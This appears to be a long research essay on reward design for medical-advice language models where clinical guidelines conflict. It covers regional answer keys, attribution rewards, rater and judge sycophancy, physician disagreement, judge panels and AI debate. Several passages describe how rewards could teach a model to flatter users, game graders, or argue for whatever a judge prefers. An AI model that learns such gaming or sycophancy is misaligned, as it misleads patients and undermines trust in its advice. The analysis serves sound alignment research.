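Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, argue that guidelines are a poor answer key even within one country. Committees write them for typical patients and update them slowly. Following a guideline may protect a doctor from a malpractice claim, but departing from it isn't in itself malpractice, so a guideline-based answer can be defensible without being the best one. Large studies estimate that doctors follow guidelines only about 55% to 60% of the time. Ignorance explains some of that gap, but Kaul and Khurshid cite a study in which doctors followed guidelines less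 closely when treating their own relatives.

The main example is a published case of an 87-year-old woman with heart failure and swollen ankles. Her diltiazem was causing the swelling, and she was taking furosemide to treat it. OpenEvidence, a medical assistant that cites guidelines, suggested more furosemide. Her doctor had stopped the diltiazem and reduced the furosemide, and she improved. This single case shows that an answer key based on guidelines can penalize good care. It doesn't show how often that happens, partly because doctors tend to publish cases in which an unusual decision worked.

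Grading against a guideline also measures how thorough a plan is. Bergamaschi and colleagues asked nine primary care doctors to write plans for 200 patients and graded the plans against BMJ Best Practice. They counted 50.5% of the plans as adherent, and 70.0% after the doctors had seen an AI recommendation. The researchers caution that doctors write short notes and order tests in stages, while a language model can easily list every textbook test. A reward based on this grading could teach a model to recommend too many tests.

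Question writers can cause the same problem in other fields. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions that experts wrote to test AI models. In 2025 FutureHouse, a research laboratory that builds AI for science, compared the exam's text-only chemistry and biology answers with published papers and reported that the papers directly contradicted about 29% of them. One question is which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The answer in the key is oganesson, an artificial element of which physicists have made only a few atoms. The exam's organizers later reported that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in a similar subset.

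The organizers kept only the questions that leading models got wrong, which probably made this worse. Suppose 5 of 100 draft questions have a wrong answer key, and the models correctly answer 80% of the other 95. The filter keeps 19 sound questions and all 5 bad ones, so the share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 21%. Reward designers who drop questions their model already answers correctly run the same risk.

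### A key for each region

A designer can instead store one answer per country. Bergamaschi and colleagues built a test this way from 82 topics that BMJ Best Practice covers in both a US and an international edition. The international edition draws on guidelines from the UK, Europe and elsewhere as well as the US. A language model listed the real differences between the two editions, and a program turned each into a patient case with two sets of criteria, producing 731 pairs.

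One pair concerns a 46-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and a ten-year cardiovascular risk of 4.5% on QRISK3, the British calculator. The US edition recommends a statin because US guidance recommends one for everyone aged 40 to 75 with type 2 diabetes. The international edition would not recommend starting one because here it follows NICE, which advises offering statins routinely at a risk of 10% or more.

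The team also wrote 630 scenarios about advice that had changed in the US edition between December 2025 and September 2026. In one, a 57-year-old man with stage 1 hypertension has a PREVENT risk of 8.4%. Doctors would have postponed drugs under the old 10% threshold but would start them under the new 7.5% one.

Seven Gemini models answered both sets of questions, and the prompt for the regional set named the region. The table gives the average share of adherent answers. The team reported several of these figures as gains, so those may be off by 0.1.

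| What the model received | Updated US guidance | US patients | International patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient description only | 70.9% | 69.2% | 58.1% |
| Web search as well | 75.5% | 68.8% | 62.3% |
| The right edition as well | 85.9% | 82.4% | 77.0% |

Without web search or documents, the models scored 11.1 points lower on international patients than on US ones. Web search added 4.2 points for international patients and 4.6 for updated guidance, while giving the models the right document added 18.9 and 15.0. A single search often returned older or US pages. Giving a model an outdated or wrong-region edition made it score lower than it did with no document.

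The models also sometimes used local terms, such as the British emergency number, 999, or the names of NHS services, while applying US criteria for diagnosis or treatment. A model judge that checks for signs of the right country could easily reward such an answer, so the grading criteria have to test the medical decision itself.

The results have some limits. All seven models were from Google's smaller Flash and Flash Lite lines, and Gemini models also wrote the scenarios and graded the answers. The grader gave the same mark as physicians on 178 of 200 plans in the main test, but the team didn't check it against physicians on the regional or updated scenarios. Both editions come from one publisher and mostly reflect rich countries.

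Grading with a regional key also requires the user's location, which many people don't mention. Suppose 70% of the users behind a set of training questions are American, and nothing in the questions shows who they are. A model that always gives the US answer earns 0.7 on average, while one that always gives the international answer earns 0.3, so the reward teaches the model to treat everyone as American. Accepting an answer that gives both rules and says where each applies would fix this, since it could earn the full point for every user.

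### Accepting any recognized position

Another rule gives full marks to any answer that matches a recognized guideline. The model no longer loses reward for following a respectable minority view, but the factual part of the reward stops influencing which side it takes, so other parts of the reward determine this. If human raters slightly prefer answers that agree with them, the model will learn to recommend tablets to people who sound keen on them and lifestyle changes to people who don't, whatever the patient's circumstances.

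A model could also combine recommendations from different guidelines into a plan that no committee would endorse. It might combine the European cardiologists' three-month delay and their lenient targets for frail patients with the US guideline's encouragement to get systolic pressure below 120. Each part would match a recognized source, so to prevent this the judge has to check the whole plan against one guideline at a time.

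The designer also has to decide which bodies count as recognized. A short list brings back the problem of a single answer key, while a long one lets the model defend nearly any answer. The seven breast screening guidelines would have supported mammograms every year from age 40, every two years from age 50, and on several schedules in between.

### Whether naming the source solves the problem

Rewarding accurate attributions seems to avoid the disagreement, because a verifier can check what the 2025 US guideline recommends without anyone having to decide which committee is right.

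A model first has to know which experts made which recommendation. Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, tested this with CPGBench, which contains 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines. The guidelines come from nine countries and regions and two international organizations, and date from 2015 to August 2025. A program wrote a conversation around each recommendation. Eight models were asked to identify the recommendation in the conversation and name the guideline it came from. In a separate task, they were asked to continue a conversation in line with the recommendation.

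| Model | Identified the recommendation | Named the guideline | Followed the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 29.7% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 13.2% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.8% | 8.0% | 45.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 79.4% | 5.3% | 21.8% |

Across all eight models, identification rates ranged from 71.1% to 89.6%, but rates for naming the guideline were only 3.6% to 29.7%. The models had learned the advice without its source. They date from April 2024 to August 2025, so newer ones probably do better, and a model with search could look up the title. Giving the exact title is also harder than writing "US guidance", which would be enough for most users.

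CPGBench uses one recommendation as the answer key for each conversation, so if two guidelines in its collection conflict, no answer can follow both. The collection covers ten years, so it may also include both a guideline and its replacement.

A reward for naming sources could make models less specific. Suppose a correct attribution earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and leaving out the name earns 0. A model that names the right guideline 30% of the time would lose 0.4 on average by trying, so it would learn to write "guidelines recommend", which omits the date and country that the verifier needs.

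An answer that names the right guideline can still be hard to check. For people at 130/80 or above with a risk below 7.5%, the American College of Cardiology's *High Blood Pressure Focus of New ACC/AHA Guideline* (2025) describes drugs as "recommended" if three to six months of lifestyle changes fail. Kanbay and colleagues describe the same advice as "reasonable". Guideline committees use such words to signal how strong a recommendation is, so a verifier that retrieved only one of these summaries could reject an answer based on the other.

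The larger problem is that true attributions can mislead. "The European Society of Hypertension reserves drugs at your level for people with heart disease" is accurate, but someone in Boston who reads only that sentence may think their doctor is overtreating them. If the reward depends only on whether attributions are supported, the model can cite whichever body agrees with the user and receive the full reward.

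Attribution alone also leaves the person without advice, so it works better as a requirement than as a source of points. The designer can require a recommendation to name the body that issued it, and give points for choosing the body whose advice applies to this patient and explaining what that advice means for them.

### Credit for describing the disagreement

A rubric can give points for telling the user that experts disagree and why. This corrects the one-sided answers that Cattan and colleagues found were common on contested questions, but it also creates an incentive for false balance, which means reporting a dispute where there isn't one. For example, all three guidelines in the first table recommend drugs for a 50-year-old with a blood pressure of 150/95. A model that has learned to mention disagreement might tell this person that experts are divided about blood pressure tablets, although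 the disagreement is about other patients.

To avoid this, the judge has to know whether guidelines conflict for the particular patient, and language models have been poor at that. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (Xie and Du, 2026) compared the rules in 12 Chinese guidelines on one family of diabetes drugs. Of the conflicts it found, 90.6% arose only in patients with two conditions at once. For example, one guideline might recommend a drug to protect the kidneys while another warns against it for people with low blood pressure. Only 37 pairs of rules gave opposite advice for exactly the same patients.

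Language models given pairs of rules directly found only 8% to 18% of the conflicts. GPT-5 had an F1 score of 0.298, while a pipeline that translated each rule into formal logic and ran a solver scored 0.861. The comparison somewhat favors the pipeline, because the test set came from the pipeline's own output, corrected by experts. Even so, a judge that misses most conflicts would give models no credit for correctly pointing them out.

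Experts also disagree to different degrees. Xie and Du cite a review of guidelines on preventing heart disease, in which only 44 of 124 groups of related recommendations were consistent. If any difference counts as a dispute, nearly every medical answer would need a paragraph about it. A more useful rubric gives points for mentioning a disagreement only if it would change what the patient does, as it would for somebody with a blood pressure of 134/84 and a risk of 8%.

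The next table marks five answers to a person in Milan whose SCORE2 risk is below 10%. An answer that only reports what a guideline recommends doesn't count as advice in the first three columns.

| Answer | US guideline as key | Key for Italy | Any recognized position | Accurate attribution | Describes the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Start tablets now." | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Change your diet and exercise first." | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
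| "The 2025 US guideline recommends tablets." | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "US guidance recommends tablets, and European guidance recommends waiting." | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "Change your diet and exercise first, as European guidance recommends. US guidance would start tablets." | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last answer is the most helpful, but no single column puts it ahead of all the other answers. A designer could put it first by adding the Italian key to the column for describing the dispute. But even the last answer leaves out how the person weighs a small fall in risk against years of taking tablets. The choice depends on this, so it needs its own criterion.

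### Letting patients' results decide

Kaul and Khurshid want to replace most of these answer keys with real patients' outcomes. They reviewed 789 treatment-related studies of language models and found that 88.9% used guidelines or human opinion as the truth. Of 4,609 clinical evaluations, only 16 were reusable tests of treatment based on real outcomes. They recommend training more on long-term patient records and testing whether models can predict the results of randomized trials. Their ultimate goal is for medical AI to help write guidelines.

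This would avoid simply rewarding orthodoxy, since a model could earn reward by being right when a committee was wrong. But in ordinary patient records, doctors have not chosen whom to treat at random. Suppose tablets cut everyone's risk by a quarter, from 16% to 12% for high-risk patients and from 4% to 3% for low-risk ones. Doctors treat 100 people, of whom 80 are high-risk, and leave another 100 untreated, of whom 20 are high-risk.

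| Group | High-risk patients who fall ill | Low-risk patients who fall ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 treated | 9.6 of 80 | 0.6 of 20 | 10.2 |
| 100 untreated | 3.2 of 20 | 3.2 of 80 | 6.4 |

If patients at higher risk are more likely to be given tablets, the treated group can do worse even though the tablets help everyone. Statisticians call this confounding. A reward based on the raw totals would teach the model to advise against tablets. A designer can compare patients with similar risk, but can match them only on details in the records.

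Randomized trials avoid this, because chance decides who gets treated. Kaul and Khurshid accept that trials can be too small, exclude many kinds of patients and measure average effects. They reply that a model can learn to predict how a trial's design distorts its result, and that data on individual participants allow estimates for smaller groups. They also concede that most medical records aren't ready for large-scale training, and propose a shift over years.

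For the tablets claim, trials could show whether the invented 25% reduction and 10% rate of side effects are right for people with a blood pressure of 134/84. Trials would not determine *V*, so a reward based entirely on outcomes has to assume a value for it. A reward that counts only heart attacks, strokes and deaths gives side effects no weight, and would favor tablets for anyone who benefits even slightly.

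### Developers' published rules

AI companies also publish rules on how their models should handle questions without a consensus. OpenAI's Model Spec asks its models to describe the significant views fairly, particularly those that reliable sources support. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude asks for balanced information and reticence on contested questions. The reticence applies mainly where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should speak plainly. Its confidence should follow the evidence even when official bodies disagree.

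That last rule conflicts with using a guideline as the answer key. If a model judged from the trials that a guideline committee was wrong and gave its honest view, a guideline-based reward would give it a lower score.

Rules about balance also work differently for medical advice than for politics. A fair account of both sides may be enough for somebody who asks about abortion law, but the person with the 134/84 reading has to decide whether to take a tablet tomorrow morning, and a balanced summary doesn't settle that. A designer could turn the rules into a rubric that gives points for stating the shared evidence plainly, naming the disagreement and, before recommending anything, asking how the person feels about taking tablets for years. A reward that scores only a single reply would have to give credit for that question, or the model will learn to guess the person's preferences instead of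 asking.

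## Leaving the claim to human raters and model judges

Many designers treat claims such as "You should start tablets now" as judgments and let people or model judges rate the whole answer. Designers can't check such a claim against an answer key, or look up online whether a patient minds side effects or risk more.

Human raters and model judges can score any claim, which makes them a convenient fallback. But some claims that look uncheckable rest partly on evidence, as the tablets claim does, and a rater who picks the more appealing answer may never consider that evidence.

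### What raters reward

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarizes an earlier analysis by Sharma and colleagues, which found that raters were slightly more likely to prefer responses that match the user's views. Researchers call excessive agreement sycophancy.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured this tendency in three datasets of human choices between answers. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had asked the question themselves. Chatbot Arena collects votes from the public, and Community Alignment uses annotators from five countries to study differences in values. A language model rated how much each answer agreed with the user and labeled the user's claims as valid, invalid, contested and so on. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable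 answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| Collection | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap, all claims | Gap, contested factual claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +9.8 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +7.8 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +1.1 |

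When two answers differed in agreeableness, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% in the third. Some of this preference is reasonable, because the more agreeable answer led by about 14 points in the first two collections when the user had made a valid factual claim. But its lead was nearly 20 points in Chatbot Arena for contested moral or personal claims. For invalid claims of that kind, it led by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and trailed by 2.3 in Community Alignment. The preference therefore depends heavily on who the raters are and what the designer asks of them.

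Training can enlarge a small preference. Suppose two answers are equally good except that one agrees with the user, and a reward model trained on these picks scores that one 0.02 higher. If training divides the scores by their standard deviation, as in the forecasting systems that drifted toward 0% and 100%, the agreeable answer gets the same boost as if it had scored 0.5 higher. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites earlier findings that some kinds of sycophancy strengthen after training on human feedback.

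The evidence on confident wording is less direct because it comes from reward models, which learn from people's choices, rather than from people. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers and tested how five reward models scored them. All five scored confident wrong answers above hedged wrong ones, the reverse of what a sensible reward model would do. Hedging the correct answer reduced their accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%.

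These questions had known answers, so the test doesn't show how a reward model scores honest doubt about a disputed treatment. But training on such scores would do little to encourage a model to write "doctors disagree about this". Fein and colleagues reduced the bias by finding the direction in the reward model's internal numbers that separates hedged from direct answers, and removing it. The corrected reward models favored direct answers on questions they ranked correctly and hedged answers on questions they got wrong. Sycophancy was harder to correct with this kind of method.

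Replacing people with model judges may make the problem worse. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), language models acting as judges preferred sycophantic answers roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Newer judges may do better, but a rubric's wording can also encourage inappropriate agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with rubrics that emphasized values such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony, and trained others with rubrics that played the same values down. After 1,000 steps, the model trained with the emphasized rubrics agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often. The team had chosen 20 values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

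### When physicians disagree about an answer

Physicians should be less easily swayed than the public, and a designer might hope that their disagreements would at least show which claims are contested. That hope can be checked with data from OpenAI's HealthBench, in which physicians marked whether replies to health questions met written criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 of these marks from 186 physicians.

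The marks cover 29,511 cases, each pairing one reply with one criterion. A median of two physicians marked each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, so two people marking at random in that proportion would disagree on about 35%. The physicians agreed more often than chance would predict, but not by a wide margin.

The researchers then found that the criterion accounted for 15.8% of the variance in the marks and the individual physician for 2.4%. The remaining 81.8% was specific to the case. Strict or lenient physicians therefore explain very little, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Medical specialty didn't help explain the disagreement either. A program given features such as the length of the reply and the wording of the criterion could barely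 predict which cases would divide physicians.

The 81.8% includes both disagreement between physicians over the same case and ordinary differences between replies, since some replies clearly meet a criterion and others clearly don't. It is therefore not the share of marks in dispute. By a rough calculation from the published pass and disagreement rates, about 60 of the 81.8 points come from physicians disagreeing over the same case.

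For 8,526 of the cases, a separate group of physicians had recorded whether the question involved uncertainty, and of what kind.

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Physicians disagreed | Odds of disagreement, compared with no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Genuine medical ambiguity only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (95% interval 0.82 to 1.25) |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (95% interval 2.13 to 3.06) |

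Missing context multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while true medical ambiguity had no detectable effect, so disagreement is a poor way to detect contested claims. If a designer labeled a case as contested whenever the physicians disagreed, the label would catch only 13.4% of the cases with medical ambiguity alone. Those cases would make up about 19% of everything labeled contested, compared with 28% of the whole set, so a random sample would on average contain a higher proportion of them.

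The task may explain this. The physicians judged whether a reply met a criterion, and nobody asked them what they would prescribe. Two doctors who would treat a blood pressure of 134/84 differently can agree that a reply "explains that the evidence is mixed". The physicians disagreed least on the criteria about hedging (19.2%) and most on those about asking for more context (30.0%).

Doctors might still disagree if they were given the person's kidney function and the other missing details, then asked directly whether they would start tablets. Detecting that disagreement would take more than two doctors. If 80% of doctors would start tablets and 20% would wait, two doctors would give the same answer 68% of the time, while five would all agree only about a third of the time.

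The analysis has other limits. Most cases (94.1%) had marks from exactly two physicians, so most disagreements had no majority. No physician marked the same case twice, so the researchers couldn't tell a considered difference of opinion from a mark the doctor might have changed a week later. The uncertainty labels describe whole questions, though the replies and criteria differ within each question. They explain only about 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it remains unexplained even when context is missing.

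### Three judges and four answers

A designer can also use several raters or model judges and choose how to combine their ratings. Suppose the model writes four answers about the 134/84 reading, and three judges rate each one from 1 to 5. A rating of 4 or 5 counts as a vote for the answer.

The first two rules use only the votes. A majority vote gives 1 to any answer with at least two votes and 0 to the rest, while the share of votes gives two thirds to an answer that two of the three judges support. The third rule, drop-on-disagreement, comes from Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*. It starts with the average rating and measures disagreement as:

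(highest rating − lowest rating) / 4

If the result is above a threshold, here 0.30, the program replaces the answer's reward with the average reward of the answers it kept.

| Answer | Ratings | Majority vote | Share of votes | Drop-on-disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Start tablets now." | 5, 5, 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 2.67 (dropped) |
| "Change your diet and exercise first." | 2, 1, 5 | 0 | 0.33 | 2.67 (dropped) |
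| "Guidelines differ at your level. How do you feel about taking tablets for years?" | 4, 4, 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| "134/84 is normal, so do nothing." | 1, 1, 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Group average | | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.67 |

Training uses only the gap between an answer's reward and the group average, so the majority vote reinforces "Start tablets now" exactly as much as the answer that explains the disagreement, and the third judge's objection has no effect.

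Using the share of votes as the reward preserves some of the disagreement, since "Start tablets now" gets a smaller reward. But it doesn't teach the model to recommend tablets two thirds of the time. If the model could only choose between recommending tablets and recommending lifestyle changes, tablets would get 0.67 and lifestyle changes 0.33 on every attempt, so the model would learn to always recommend tablets. To make the model report the split, a designer could ask it what share of doctors would start tablets and use the Brier score to grade its answer as a forecast of a randomly chosen doctor's vote.

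Under drop-on-disagreement, both disputed recommendations earn the group average, so they give the model no training signal. The explanation still earns a positive signal and the false reassurance a negative one. This is sensible for a claim on which the judges split, but if they split over every answer that recommends something, only answers without a recommendation can earn a positive signal. "Ask your doctor", rated 4 by everyone, would have done as well as the third answer.

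The rule also depends on the most extreme ratings, so it drops more answers as the panel grows. If each judge had a 5% chance of giving a wildly wrong rating, two judges would drop about 10% of answers and ten would drop about 40%. Liu and colleagues warn that the rule could discard a case in which one judge notices a danger that the others miss.

Agreement can be misleading too. If all three judges had learned mainly from American medical pages, they might each rate "Start tablets now" at 5 for a patient in Milan, and the program would drop nothing. Judges that had learned the same outdated guideline could also agree on a threshold that no longer applies.

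### What a panel adds in training

Liu and colleagues tested panels of two judges. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on medical questions and scored the results on the English part of HealthBench, where higher is better. With the same rubrics and a single judge, the score ranged from 0.296 to 0.339 depending on which of five judges they used. The untrained model scored 0.257, so the gap between the highest and lowest of these scores was about half the improvement with the best judge.

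Averaging the scores of two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1, gave 0.307, between the results from using each alone. Dropping the answers with the most disagreement, roughly 5% of the total, raised this to 0.347. The best result, 0.364, came from another pair, with each judge also weighted by its confidence.

To measure confidence, the program computes the variance of a judge's rating from the probability the judge assigns to each possible rating, then weights the judge by 1 / (1 + variance). Suppose one judge puts all its probability on 5, and another splits its probability evenly between 2 and 4. The second judge has an average rating of 3, a variance of 1 and a weight of 0.5, so the combined rating is (5 + 0.5 × 3) / 1.5 = 4.33, compared with a plain average of 4. When no answers were dropped, this weighting scored 0.330, slightly worse than either judge alone.

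The gain from dropping is sensitive to the threshold. On a sample of 1,000 HealthBench questions, the first pair scored 0.314 with no dropping and 0.330 with the threshold at 0.30. The score fell to 0.273 at a threshold of 0.35 and to 0.251 at 0.15, below the untrained model's 0.266. These swings suggest that chance differences between training runs matter a good deal. The team also chose 0.30 using questions from the same test as the main result, which probably inflates that result. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it chose the threshold on separate questions, and the panel scored 0.412 against 0.406 for the best single judge, a difference within the range of chance.

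### Judges that reject too much

Combining judges can reduce random errors, but it doesn't correct an error that most of them make. Model judges often reject claims that people accept, including sound ones.

In *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), experts in journalism, policy and intelligence work judged answers to political questions. Their agreement on whether an answer was neutral was 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.39 on whether evidence supported a single claim. Being about facts did not make these claims easier to judge, just as people found some review claims hard to label even when they were factual in form. The experts had a detailed flowchart for judging neutrality, which probably helped them agree on it.

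Most of the disagreement over claims concerned how strictly to apply the standard. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem, and experts could reasonably differ on how much evidence "most" requires. Their instructions were to mark a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicted it, and true in cases of ambiguity or legitimate disagreement. Under that rule, conflicting claims such as "start tablets now" and "wait before starting tablets" could both count as true.

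The model judge was supposed to follow the same rule, but it rejected many claims that the experts accepted. A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 of these rejections and found that 60% were correct or involved a real ambiguity, while the other 40% were mistakes. In one case from the 60%, the claim described all restrictions on Iran's missile program as expired when some remained. Used as a reward, this judge would discourage some contested claims that the experts' rule protects, along with some that are simply true.

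Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, found a similar bias in judges that check citations. They built a long report, deliberately falsified or miscited about 60% of its claims, and extracted 624 pairs of a claim and its cited source. Six language models judged whether each source was relevant and whether it supported the claim. The models failed to agree on 378 of the 1,248 decisions, and a person settled those and reviewed the rest.

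In 44% of the 378 disputes, only one of the six models dissented, and in 12% they split evenly. No model reliably matched the person in these disputes, and agreement with the final label ranged from 38% to 85% on relevance and from 43% to 67% on support. Many disputes over relevance arose because the instructions asked whether the source provided "supporting information", which overlapped with the question about support. As with the physicians, an unclear task caused disagreement that had little to do with whether the facts were contested.

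Leung and colleagues describe such disagreement as reward noise, because the same citation can earn or lose reward depending on which judge marks it. They recommend choosing judges that agree closely or combining several. Combining judges would help less with strictness, because all eight that the team tested accepted fewer sources as relevant than they should have, measured against the final labels. When judging support, the judges rejected from 18.3% to 47.0% of sound citations, depending on the judge.

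Suppose an accepted citation earns 1, a rejected one loses 1 and no citation earns 0. A sound citation would then earn 0.63 on average from the most accepting of these judges and 0.06 from the strictest. Under the strictest judge, the model would gain almost nothing by citing good sources and would do better to leave out slightly doubtful ones. The researchers didn't train a model to test this. Their results also come from a single report full of planted errors, so the rates may differ for ordinary answers.

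### Two models arguing before a judge

A designer can give one judge better material instead of adding judges. In a debate, two models argue opposite sides of a claim and a person or another model decides which is right. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested this on 121 claims about COVID-19 in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. Each participant judged a claim true or false, questioned the models over three rounds, and judged it again. In the comparison condition, a single adviser argued for one side, which was correct half the time.

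Participants were right 70.1% of the time after a debate, up from 63.2% before it, and 60.0% of the time after hearing one adviser, down slightly from 61.4%. Debate's advantage was 15.2 percentage points among people with mainstream views and a statistically insignificant 4.7 points among skeptics.

When participants with mainstream views started with the right answer and a single persuasive adviser argued against it, only 39.5% still had the right answer at the end. A rater who reads one confident answer, with nobody to point out its errors, is in a similar position. Debate also improved calibration, with a Brier score of 0.231 against 0.335 for the single adviser. But always saying 50% would have scored 0.25, so even after a debate the participants' confidence was only slightly more informative than that.

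Each session took about 11 minutes, so judging 1,000 claims this way would take over 180 hours. Model judges would be cheaper, and in the same study GPT-4o did about as well as people, at 69.8%. It reached 78.5% when the researchers gave it a participant's background and beliefs and showed the debaters that profile.

The choice of claims limits how far these results apply to contested advice. The researchers used a language model to filter out claims whose truth depends heavily on time, then made the final selection by hand. This kept the answer key stable, but it also removed claims like the drug threshold, on which two debaters could each cite a real guideline from a different year. Every remaining claim had a true or false label from experts who checked it against scientific papers. The experiment gives no evidence that experts disagreed about these claims, though the public did.

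A debate over whether somebody with a blood pressure of 134/84 should start medication has no ground-truth label, and the verdict would depend partly on how heavily the judge weighs side effects. Rewarding the model for winning would teach it to argue for whatever the judge already values.
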